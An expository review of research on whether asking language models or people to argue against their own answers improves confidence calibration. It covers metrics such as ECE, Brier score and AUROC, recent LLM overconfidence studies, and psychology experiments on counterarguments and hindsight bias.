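# When making a language model argue against its own answer improves or distorts its confidence

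## Confidence, calibration and the request for counterarguments

Large language models can attach a probability to an answer, but that probability is often too high. A common remedy, taken from research on human judgment, is to make the model give reasons why its answer may be wrong before it settles on a probability. A counterargument, or objection, is any such reason, whether against the answer or for a rival one. A counterargument step is an instruction that makes a person or model produce counterarguments before giving a final answer or confidence.

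Suppose a user asks a model when Wellington became the capital of New Zealand. The model answers 1865 and puts its confidence at 90%. The user then tells it to list reasons why it may be wrong. It replies that Parliament had already met in Wellington in 1862 and that some accounts may date the change differently, and it lowers its confidence to 70%. The answer is right, so lowering the confidence made it less accurate. If the model had answered 1862, the same drop would have been an improvement.

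Real cases are just as uneven. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote software patches, and other agents built on the same model estimated the chance that each patch worked. An ordinary reviewer gave one patch 92%, and a reviewer told to look for bugs first gave it 85%. On another patch the estimates were 85% and 25%, because the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later part of the program would drop the field the patch had added. Both patches failed, so the lower estimate was better each time, but 85% is still a poor forecast for a patch that does not work. Judging the instruction itself requires looking at many answers together.

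### What makes one figure better than another

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, it is well calibrated when 80 of them are right. If only 65 are right, its confidence is 15 percentage points too high.

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy over a set of answers; a negative result is underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of nine percentage points.

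Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that average. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to half its answers and 50% to the other half, and 70% of each half are correct. Its average overconfidence is zero, even though its confidence in every answer is 20 points away from the accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this cancellation. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In this example, the ECE is 0.20. Researchers group answers in different ways, which affects the ECE, so small differences between papers mean little.

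The Brier score, which doesn't require grouping answers, is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. An answer at 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong; at 70% the scores are 0.09 and 0.49. Moving from 90% to 70% raises the score by 0.08 on a right answer and lowers it by 0.32 on a wrong one, so it improves the average whenever fewer than 80% of such answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model gets its best expected Brier score only by reporting its actual probability estimate. Reporting 50% on every answer scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

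Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. If two right answers have confidences of 90% and 60% and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Lowering all four confidences by twenty percentage points leaves AUROC at 0.75 because their order doesn't change.

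A model's confidence can help discriminate between problems it will solve and problems it won't, even when it is badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that were valid and still open, its mean forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine, about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had forecast 50% for every problem, but its AUROC was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the ranking to decide which problems to work on while ignoring the percentages. Choosing problems by the model's own high forecasts probably widened the gap between its forecasts and its success rate, because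 this favours problems where the model overestimates its chances.

### Asking for a number and reading token probabilities

The simplest way to learn a model's confidence is to ask for it. This works with any system that returns text, including closed models, but the stated confidence depends on how the request is worded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, held 99 trivia answers fixed for each of two models and asked for confidence again in equivalent words, once as a chance of being right and once as a chance of being wrong. The figures moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. A counterargument step that shifts individual figures by five points has done no more than a paraphrase would, unless the shifts are consistently in one direction.

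The other way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it computes as it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, one can take the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 1.

Confidence in free-text answers has to be measured indirectly, and *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to do it. The prompt shows the model the question and its own proposed answer, then asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model then gives to option A. The largest model's P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% when the prompt had no worked examples, but it was reasonably well calibrated with 20. Showing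 the model several of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on short answers.

Training after pretraining changes a model's token probabilities, so they aren't a neutral record of what it knows. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 3.7 points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE.

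Studies disagree on whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are more trustworthy. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six tuned models about each of the four options, P(True) had a lower ECE than a stated percentage in all six. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, it was 0.11 against 0.41. Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with the probability of the answer token in GPT-4o and two Llama models and found stated confidence slightly better. The studies' designs differ in ways that affect this comparison. Asking about every option means that three of every four answers under review are wrong, so a habit of stating high percentages greatly increases ECE. Michael and colleagues looked only at the favoured option, and their models had reasoned in writing first. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the next answer token will almost certainly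 be C, however shaky the reasoning was. An answer token's probability has the same problem when it is measured after a written list of objections.

P(True) and stated confidence can also respond differently to the same event. In the conversations that *Not One Belief* (2026) analyses, P(True) barely changed when someone repeated the question or agreed with the answer, and changed mainly when a rival answer contradicted it. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it changed with the number of turns regardless of the evidence. A drop in stated confidence after a counterargument step may therefore be partly due to the extra turn itself.

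### Four things a counterargument step can do

Take 100 answers, each at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right. The answers stay as they are and only the confidence changes.

| Outcome | Confidence after the step | Confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better calibration | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| No change | 90% | +20 points | 0.25 |
| Inflated confidence | 95% | +25 points | 0.27 |
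| Overcorrection | 50% | −20 points | 0.25 |

Overcorrection means lowering confidence or changing answers more than the objections warrant. In this example, the overcorrected model scores as badly as the one that did not adjust for objections at all.

Even the best row of the table doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, because every answer there ends at 70%. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this problem and found that telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but lowered its estimates about as much for working patches (11 points) as for broken ones (12 points). Rescaling the ordinary estimates with a standard statistical method gave a far better ECE of 0.01. With Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates fell 16 points for broken patches and 8 for working ones, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Those estimates seem to reflect real information about the patches,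 though with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) put several models through five rounds of self-critique, in which a model reviews its own answer with no new outside information. Over the rounds, Llama's confidence fell, Qwen's rose, and that of two models trained for longer reasoning stayed mostly steady. Averaged over the models, calibration got worse on factual questions and slightly better on mathematics. For Qwen's stated confidence, ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.238 on one set of factual questions and stayed at about 0.61 on a set of hard mathematics problems. The direction of the effect depends on the model, so a result from one family is weak evidence about another.

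All of this assumes that the model keeps its answer. After listing objections, it may switch, and its new confidence figure then applies to the new answer. If the model in the Wellington case switches from 1865 at 90% to 1862 at 75%, its confidence in 1865 can be no more than 25%. Someone who compares only the two figures would record a drop of 15 points, when confidence in 1865 has fallen by at least 65.

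Changes of answer need their own measures. The cave rate is the share of initially right answers that the model abandons after a challenge or review, and the correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. The two rates apply to groups of different sizes, so the same percentage represents a different number of answers in each. If 80 of 100 answers start out right, a cave rate of 10% loses eight of them, and the model must correct 40% of the 20 wrong answers to offset that loss.

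### How overconfident current models are

The nine-point average in Michael and colleagues combines results that vary widely by task. The models tested, from 2024 and 2025, were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and when judging whether a supplied answer was fabricated. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

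The same researchers ran a test that varied only difficulty. Models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Official life tables give the true probability. For a margin of one year, models stated 34% on average when the truth was about 10%. For a margin of twenty years, they stated 81% when the truth was 92%. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect, and it appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

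This is also a problem for any remedy that only lowers confidence. An instruction that lowered every confidence figure by ten points would improve calibration on the logic puzzles but worsen it on the science trivia.

Calibration varies more among newer models. On the 200 multiple-choice questions of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had Brier scores of 0.103, while five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in the set, so it would gain little from being made to doubt its answers more. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gave models financial questions along with the relevant documents. GPT-5.6-sol put every one of its 123 answers at 90% or higher, averaging 98.5%, and got 83% right. Claude Fable 5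 was close to calibrated on answers it put at 90% or higher, but only 65% of the 20 answers it put in the eighties were right. The test had only 41 questions, each run three times. The automatic grader also failed some answers that were correct in substance, so the true gap between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and its accuracy is probably smaller.

Token probabilities also tend to be too high. In *PROOF* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, the probabilities exceeded accuracy by 7.5 to 45 points among the more accurate open-weight models.

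The largest gaps between confidence and accuracy come from long tasks with many chances to fail. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the ordinary reviewers predicted that 61% to 77% of patches would work, depending on the model, but 22% to 35% did. The gaps on the open conjectures are also among the largest.

Models can produce objections when asked. Hills (2025) followed ChatGPT-4o's answers with the question in the paper's title, *Could you be wrong*. When asked about the claim that too much choice puts people off choosing, the model first described the effect without mentioning the failed replications, but it mentioned them immediately after the follow-up question. Hills did not measure confidence, so the demonstration does not show whether the objections would have improved a stated probability.

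Michael and colleagues write that getting people to reflect on why they might be wrong is among the most useful general remedies for human overconfidence, and they suggest that prompts or training that encourage self-criticism could do the same for models. Their evidence is indirect, because the study did not test a counterargument step. On the life-expectancy questions, models that reason at length before answering had an average ECE of 0.04, against 0.15 for ordinary chat models, and the researchers see a parallel with human reflection. But reasoning models differ from chat models in much besides self-criticism. Research on the remedy in people goes back to experiments published in 1980, in which participants wrote down reasons against their own answers.

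## Asking people for reasons against their answer

By the late 1970s, psychologists had found that people are usually too confident in their answers to general-knowledge questions. Even answers that people called certain were wrong about 20% of the time. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) considered two explanations. People might judge the evidence well but choose a poor number to express how sure they feel. Or they might judge the evidence badly, recalling facts that support their answer and neglecting facts that contradict it. If neglect is the cause, having people write down the contradicting facts should improve their calibration, even without being told which answers were right.

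### The 1980 experiments

In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, they simply chose an answer and stated a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For ten more questions of similar difficulty, they first filled in a table with four boxes, for reasons in favour of each answer and reasons against each. Koriat and colleagues asked them to list every reason they could find, including vague memories and gut feelings, and to rate the strength of each from 1 to 7. This took about three minutes a question. The volunteers then chose an answer and stated a probability.

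The second experiment used a much shorter task. Its 200 volunteers answered 30 ordinary questions. For 30 more, they chose an answer, wrote reasons, and then stated a probability. One group wrote the best reason for its answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

Each cell below gives the result on the ordinary questions first, then on the questions with writing. The calibration score is like ECE, except that it squares each gap before averaging, and zero is perfect.

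| What people wrote | Answers right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 62.9%, 66.9% | 72.0%, 69.7% | 9.1, 2.8 | 0.022, 0.005 |
| One supporting reason | 62.4%, 62.2% | 72.2%, 71.6% | 9.8, 9.4 | 0.020, 0.018 |
| One counterargument | 63.8%, 65.3% | 71.3%, 70.4% | 7.4, 5.2 | 0.015, 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5%, 64.6% | 71.2%, 70.3% | 6.7, 5.7 | 0.012, 0.006 |

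The four-box table cut overconfidence by 6.3 points. Confidence fell by 2.3 points and accuracy rose by 4.0, although the rise in accuracy could have been due to chance. The Brier score fell from 0.246, hardly better than stating 50% every time, to 0.209. Koriat and colleagues compared the improvement with that from a training course, and the two were about the same size. In the course, people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received feedback on their calibration after every session.

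The table of reasons always came after the ordinary questions and took far more work, so practice or effort might explain the first result. The second experiment makes both explanations unlikely, because people who wrote a supporting reason had the same practice and also did extra work, yet their results barely changed. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people think of supporting reasons on their own, so asking for one adds nothing.

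The evidence for a single counterargument is weaker than the usual summary of the study suggests. The calibration score improved by a statistically significant amount only in the group that wrote a counterargument alone. But it improved by the same 0.006 in the group that wrote one reason of each kind, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a supporting reason spoils the effect. On the ordinary questions, where all three groups followed the same procedure, their scores already ranged from 0.012 to 0.020, a difference larger than that improvement. The fall in overconfidence among people who wrote only a counterargument could also be due to chance.

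Koriat and colleagues had expected the mixed task to help, so they looked at what people had written. Counterarguments given alongside a supporting reason were seldom independent of it, and some merely qualified it. To test whether people needed to write before choosing, as they had in the first experiment, the researchers had another 44 people write one reason for each answer and then choose. Their calibration didn't improve either, perhaps because they had made up their minds before they started writing.

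### Why confidence did not follow the counterarguments

Writing a single counterargument was hard. Of the 66 people asked to do it, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and people seemed to find it harder than writing one reason for their answer and one against it. Koriat and colleagues left those 11 out of the main analysis, but calibration improved significantly with or without them. Later experiments found that struggling to think of many objections can raise confidence, but neither experiment by Koriat and colleagues required many. Even with the four-box table, people wrote an average of 3.17 reasons per question across all the boxes and left about a third of the boxes empty.

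In the first experiment, confidence closely followed the rated strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, with a correlation of 0.66. When people rated that reason below 3, they stated less than 60% confidence on average, and when they rated it 7, they stated about 90%. Confidence was almost unrelated to the strength of the counterarguments. The correlation was 0.00 for the first reason for the rejected answer and −0.02 for the first reason against the chosen one. The number of counterarguments hardly mattered either, with correlations of −0.06 and −0.07. It seems odd that counterarguments should improve calibration if people ignore them when deciding how confident to be.

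Koriat and colleagues' explanation is that having to write counterarguments makes people less confident in general than they are on questions without that task, but they still use the supporting reasons to decide which of the answers they argued against deserve more confidence. For example, someone who would ordinarily state 90% on one question and 70% on another would state 85% and 65% after writing counterarguments to both answers, regardless of which counterargument was stronger.

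On this account, the task would correct people's average confidence without helping them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. But the data suggest it may have helped them do this. Resolution, a component of the Brier score, is larger when accuracy differs more between levels of confidence. It doubled in the first experiment, from 0.009 to 0.018, though this too could be due to chance.

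### Evidence or a hint

A simpler explanation for a general fall in confidence could be that people who have to write, question after question, why they may be wrong take this as a hint that the experimenter wants lower figures. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, two of whom were among the original researchers, later raised this possibility in *Categorical Confidence* (1983). They wrote that the few procedures that had worked against overconfidence "seem to be directive in character". Such procedures may push people's figures in the right direction without giving them a better sense of how much they know. Telling a language model to look for its own errors gives it the same hint. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex gave lower estimates for working and broken patches alike, as one would expect from a hint.

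Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on the same team's research for the US Navy, gives reasons to doubt that a hint explains everything. People had not changed their confidence figures after learning that others were overconfident, or after being told to feel free to state 50% when guessing. The report also describes an experiment by Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein that gave no hint. People who saw a question with two possible answers were less overconfident and better calibrated than those who saw it with one, which fits the idea that a rival answer makes people think of contradicting evidence. But nobody in that comparison had to write reasons, and when the researchers asked a separate group for reasons for and against their answers, performance did not improve.

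The same report describes people who had corrected only their average confidence. Eight academics who specialised in confidence judgments, and knew the research on overconfidence, answered 500 general-knowledge questions. They had learned to give lower numbers, and their average confidence was slightly below their accuracy, but they were no more sensitive than untrained people to how much they knew about each question. A hint to lower one's confidence doesn't help anyone choose a better answer, so it would be hard to explain the rise in right answers with the four-box table this way. But that rise wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence against the hint as an explanation.

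Better evidence comes from research on social judgment. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, ran two experiments with 150 participants. One examined how people assess new evidence on social issues, and the other how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, telling people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. If participants had only been trying to please the experimenter, the instruction to be fair should have worked better, because it makes what the experimenter wants more obvious. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also reduced bias. However, the experiments measured how people handle evidence, and they didn't measure calibration.

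Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found a similar benefit for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. Their arguments addressed a specific number that was distorting the estimate. Someone answering a trivia question may have no such distortion to correct, or may be unable to recall anything that contradicts a wrong answer.

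### Where counterarguments made no difference

People might benefit more from being given good counterarguments than from thinking of their own. Allwood and Granhag (1996) tested this in *The Effects of Arguments on Realism in Confidence Judgments*. In their first experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions and then read a prepared argument for or against their answer before rating their confidence. Some also read a reply to that argument. Calibration tended to improve while overconfidence tended to increase, but the only significant effect was an increase in overconfidence in one of the four conditions.

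Calibration can improve while average overconfidence rises, because overconfidence on some answers offsets underconfidence on others in the average. Suppose people are 10 points overconfident on half their answers and 10 points underconfident on the rest, so their average overconfidence is zero. If they become 5 points overconfident on every answer, each error shrinks from 10 points to 5, but average overconfidence rises to 5 points.

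In Allwood and Granhag's second experiment, the same people wrote their own counterarguments on some questions, read supplied ones on others, and did neither on the rest. Their confidence was no more realistic in one case than in another, even though they rated the supplied counterarguments as stronger than their own. This is consistent with the correlations from 1980, which showed no relation between the strength of counterarguments and confidence.

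The largest test took place outside the laboratory. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers to pick a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, name the minimum outcome they would count as a win, and state the probability of achieving at least that. Of the 481 lawyers whose cases the researchers could follow to the end, 212 had to give reasons why they might fail before stating a probability, and the other 269 did not.

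Mean confidence was 64.3% in both groups, and the lawyers achieved their goals in about 57% of cases. Among predictions above 60%, where overconfidence was worst, mean confidence was 75.7% for lawyers who had given reasons and 76.6% for the others. The groups differed only among predictions under 45%, where lawyers who had not given reasons first were underconfident and those who had were well calibrated, but this comparison involved only 65 people.

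Eighteen of the 212 lawyers gave no reason, and across both groups, 42% of those who gave any reasons gave just one. The first reason was usually about the facts of the case, the judge or the jury, and only 3% of first reasons were about the skill, preparation or experience of either side's lawyer. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers start from the outcome they want and adjust too little for what could go wrong. Lawyers also have some control over the result, which may make them underrate what they can't control, and their work requires them to show confidence to clients. Earlier experiments with simulated disputes had reduced bias by making people consider the weaknesses of their own side. The researchers think commitment to a real case may make people more resistant to this method.

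The result does not rule out a benefit as small as the one Koriat and colleagues found. Even with 481 lawyers, the probabilities varied so much that the data are compatible with a difference between the groups of up to about four points in either direction. In the 1980 experiments, mean confidence fell by only 2.3 points with the four-box table and by 0.9 points with a single counterargument. The larger part of the gain from the four-box table came from people switching to better answers. The lawyers could not gain accuracy this way because they were predicting success at a goal they had already set.

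### Thinking about the other answer

*Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that other researchers also had difficulty replicating the 1980 result, and it proposes a different cause of overconfidence. In this account, one answer feels more familiar, and people search their memory for an explanation of why it is true. The explanation is usually good enough to make them confident, and they hardly consider the other answer. In the neglected-evidence explanation, by contrast, people think about both answers but favour evidence for the one they prefer. If people are neglecting the other answer altogether, they need to consider that it might be true, and looking for faults in their preferred answer may not make them do that.

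To test this, the researchers had students take a personal finance quiz with two possible answers per question. Some students chose an answer and stated their confidence in it. Others judged each answer separately, as if it were the only one shown, and stated the probability that it was true. These two probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, so the researchers divided the chosen answer's probability by the sum of the two. A student who gave 80% to the chosen answer and 40% to the other would have a confidence of 67%.

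In a first experiment with 184 students, judging each answer separately reduced students' confidence and overconfidence. In a second experiment with 141 students, some also had to assume that each answer was true and explain why before giving its probability. These students were the least overconfident group, and were underconfident on some questions.

The quiz could also show whether this was more than a general drop in confidence. Each question came with either a tempting wrong answer or an easily dismissed one, and people should be less sure when the wrong answer is tempting. In the first experiment, students who answered in the usual way were only slightly less confident when it was tempting (by 0.15 standard deviations), but those who chose an answer and then judged each one separately were much less confident (by 0.67). The second experiment had the same pattern, with 0.03 for the usual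 method and 0.40 for written explanations, but the difference between methods was not statistically significant. Part of the general drop may come from the arithmetic, because dividing each probability by their sum lowers confidence whenever the two add up to more than 100%.

Sieck and colleagues also suggest why listing reasons often fails. People don't store what they know as reasons for and against particular answers, so asking for such reasons may make that knowledge harder to recall.

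### Asking what is missing

People can consider every counterargument they know of and still be overconfident, because they may lack the decisive fact. *Known Unknowns*, by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, compared asking people for counterarguments with asking them what information they were missing. In one experiment, 254 students answered eight questions with four possible answers each. One group gave two reasons for answers they had rejected. Another named two unknown facts that would help them decide, such as whether a certain car is a saloon or an SUV when the question is which car has the largest engine. A third group did neither.

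| Group | Answers right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra task | 37.6% | 61.1% | 23.5 |
| Reasons for rejected answers | 44.2% | 61.4% | 17.2 |
| Missing information | 41.3% | 56.8% | 15.5 |

Asking people for counterarguments did not change their confidence but raised their accuracy by almost seven points. Walters and colleagues think that people who look for evidence for an answer they rejected sometimes realise it is better and switch to it. Asking people to name missing information lowered their confidence, and its effect on accuracy could have been due to chance.

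They then tested 250 adults on two-choice questions drawn at random from a very large pool. Each person answered ten questions without an extra task and ten with one. This time counterarguments did not raise accuracy. They lowered confidence by two points and overconfidence from 4.5 points to 3.4, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Considering missing information reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. It reduced overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8 on topics where people were ordinarily overconfident, and hardly changed the gap between confidence and accuracy on other topics. The difference between the two kinds of topic narrowly missed statistical significance. If real, it would make the method far more useful than one that lowers confidence on every topic. Missing information and counterarguments did not differ significantly in their effect on overconfidence in either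 experiment.

In *Considering the Knowledge You Have*, also from 1996, Allwood and Granhag had people assess how much they knew about the general area before each question. This made their confidence more realistic in two of three experiments, including one in which they had to give examples of things they didn't know. But when these people estimated at the end how many questions they had got right, their estimates were too low, especially after they had listed gaps in their knowledge. Thinking about what they don't know can therefore make people overcorrect too. Listing gaps also requires some expertise, as Walters and colleagues point out, because people can't name a missing fact if they don't know that it matters.

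### What separates the successes from the failures

Asking for reasons on both sides has the worst record. In 1980, groups that wrote one reason of each kind did not improve significantly, whether they chose their answer before or after writing. Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein also found no significant improvement. Walters and colleagues had 134 students list whatever made them more or less confident on three questions, and the students were about as overconfident on those as on seven questions without a list. The exception is the four-box table, which made people look for reasons for and against each answer and took minutes per question. Its thoroughness may be why it worked, but no experiment has compared it directly with a shorter version.

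Better answers accounted for most of the gain from the four-box table and all of the gain from counterarguments in the first comparison by Walters and colleagues. This helps to explain why the lawyers, who had no other answer to switch to, did not benefit. But being able to change an answer isn't enough, because the people in the second comparison by Walters and colleagues could do so and became no more accurate.

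A personal stake may also matter. The lawyers were predicting their own success, and Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues mention another study in which imagining pessimistic scenarios didn't make people less optimistic about their own plans. But the lawyers differed from the students in the 1980 experiments in many other ways, so we can't tell whether having a stake explains their result. Only Allwood and Granhag compared people's own counterarguments with ones supplied to them. Neither kind helped, so their experiment provides little evidence about which is better when counterarguments do work.

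The tasks that made people consider that a rival answer might be true, or think about what they didn't know, lowered confidence more than a request for counterarguments usually did. Most of that evidence comes from a few laboratory experiments with quiz questions. The number of counterarguments may also matter, but none of these experiments varied that number while keeping the rest of the task the same.

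## Why struggling to find objections can raise confidence

The number of counterarguments requested could matter because people may judge an answer by how hard the objections were to find, as well as by the objections themselves. Someone who is asked for ten reasons an answer may be wrong and gets stuck after four might decide that little is wrong with it. Psychologists use the term "ease of retrieval" for how easy or hard it feels to bring things to mind. The idea that people treat this feeling as evidence comes from research on how they judge their own personalities.

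### Recalling six examples or twelve

In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) asked 40 female students at a German university to describe either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. In pretests, most people could easily think of eight or nine examples but struggled to get past ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness on a ten-point scale. Those who described 12 assertive occasions rated themselves as less assertive (5.2) than those who described 6 (6.3), even though they had recalled more examples of being assertive. Those who described 12 unassertive occasions rated themselves as more assertive (6.2) than those who described 6 (5.2).

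Schwarz and colleagues concluded that the students had reasoned from the difficulty of finding examples, assuming that examples would come to mind more easily if they really were assertive. The result narrowly missed statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern with smaller, statistically significant differences. The researchers also considered whether people with long lists had run out of good examples and ended with weak ones. Two judges rated the last two examples from a sample of the lists, and those from the long lists were no weaker than those from the short ones.

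A third experiment tested whether the feeling of ease or difficulty was responsible by giving 78 students another explanation for it. The students listened to meditation music while they recalled their examples. The researchers told some that the music helped people remember assertive behaviour, and others that it helped people remember unassertive behaviour. Students in the second group who struggled to recall assertive behaviour could therefore blame the music. The earlier pattern returned among students who could not attribute the ease or difficulty to the music, but it reversed among those who could. After the reversal, students with 12 assertive examples rated themselves higher than those with six, at 4.8 against 3.9 on a nine-point scale.

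Almost all of that reversal came from the students with short lists. Among those who recalled six assertive examples, the rating was 3.9 if they could credit the music with the ease and 5.6 if they couldn't. Among those who recalled 12, it was 4.8 if they could blame the music for the difficulty and 4.5 if they couldn't. The unassertive examples showed the same imbalance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people discount ease when they can explain it away than that they do the same with difficulty, and a long list of objections produces difficulty. Each group also had only nine or ten students.

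### Ten ways a war could have ended differently

The research on objections concerns hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how likely they would have thought that outcome was beforehand. The usual remedy is to think of reasons it could have turned out otherwise, which closely resembles asking a model to argue against its own answer.

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) tested whether asking for many reasons stops this remedy from working. Students read a paragraph about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some weren't told who won. The others read either that the British had won or that the Gurkhas had, and most of these students then listed two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the first experiment, 56 students estimated the probability that the losing side could have won.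 In the second, 79 students estimated the probability they would have given to the reported outcome if they hadn't known it. The table shows the first experiment's estimates subtracted from 100%.

| Group | Probability of the reported outcome, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Did not learn who won | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| Knew the outcome, no list | not tested | 58.2% |
| Knew the outcome, asked for two thoughts | 55.3% | 54.3% |
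| Knew the outcome, asked for ten thoughts | 75.9% | 68.0% |

Students asked to list ten ways the war could have gone differently thought the outcome was more predictable than did students who listed nothing. They rated the task 6 out of 7 for difficulty, while students asked for a short list rated theirs 3. Those asked for ten produced an average of only 6.7 thoughts in the first experiment and 8.8 in the second. Sanna and colleagues concluded that the students took the difficulty as a sign that the war could have ended differently in only a few ways.

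The evidence that a short list helps is much weaker. Students who listed two thoughts gave estimates that did not differ significantly from those of students who didn't know the outcome, or from those of students who knew the outcome and listed nothing, so the short list may have had no effect. Sanna and colleagues also report that students who found the task harder thought the outcome more probable, with a correlation of 0.78. But this figure combines the two-thought and ten-thought groups, which differed on both measures, so some correlation would appear even if the feeling of difficulty had no influence on anyone's estimate.

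A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003), gave people a reason to interpret the difficulty differently. People listed 4 or 12 ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 was again difficult and increased hindsight bias, except when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, where there was a trend toward less bias. If this is right, the effect of difficulty on judgment depends on what people think caused the difficulty.

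Similarly, struggling to find supporting reasons seems to lower confidence. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Small found that people who listed many reasons for the outcome that had occurred thought it less likely. Contracting the brow muscles, as people do when they concentrate, makes thinking feel harder without changing how many reasons they have to find. It had the same effect as a long list, both for reasons supporting the outcome and for thoughts about alternatives.

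All of these experiments measure hindsight bias rather than confidence in an answer. The participants knew what had happened, or had been told, and judged how predictable it was. They had no answer of their own that could be right or wrong, so the results can't show whether calibration improved. Someone who concludes "it was bound to happen" after a difficult search may plausibly also conclude "I must be right" after struggling to find objections to an answer, but that is an extrapolation.

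The data are also open to doubt. Lawrence Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another researcher, Uri Simonsohn, reported odd statistical patterns in his work. According to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*, journals have retracted eight of his papers, including one about feelings of ease in judgments of the past. The three hindsight papers are not among them. But in a 2021 blog post on Replication Index, *Aber bitte ohne Sanna*, the psychologist Uli Schimmack looked at nine effects from six of Sanna's unretracted papers on ease of retrieval, including the three on hindsight. All nine effects were larger than one standard deviation, far above what other researchers usually find, and he argued that nobody should cite the studies as evidence.

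Norbert Schwarz, who co-wrote the three hindsight papers, replied under the post that he had no reason to think the patterns would fail to replicate, because they matched many other studies. He also said that the size of such effects varies with the topic, and that the hindsight tasks were unusual because they involved events people knew little about. He had helped plan the experiments, but Sanna ran them at another university. Until an independent researcher repeats the experiments, their results are better treated as a hypothesis about long lists of objections than as a finding.

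### Surviving an attack

People can also become more confident because their opinion seems to have survived an attack, even if they didn't have to list many objections. In experiments that Tormala and Petty published in 2002, people argued against a message that contradicted their opinion. Some believed the message's arguments were strong, and others believed they were weak. Both groups ended up with similar opinions, but those who thought they had resisted strong arguments were more certain.

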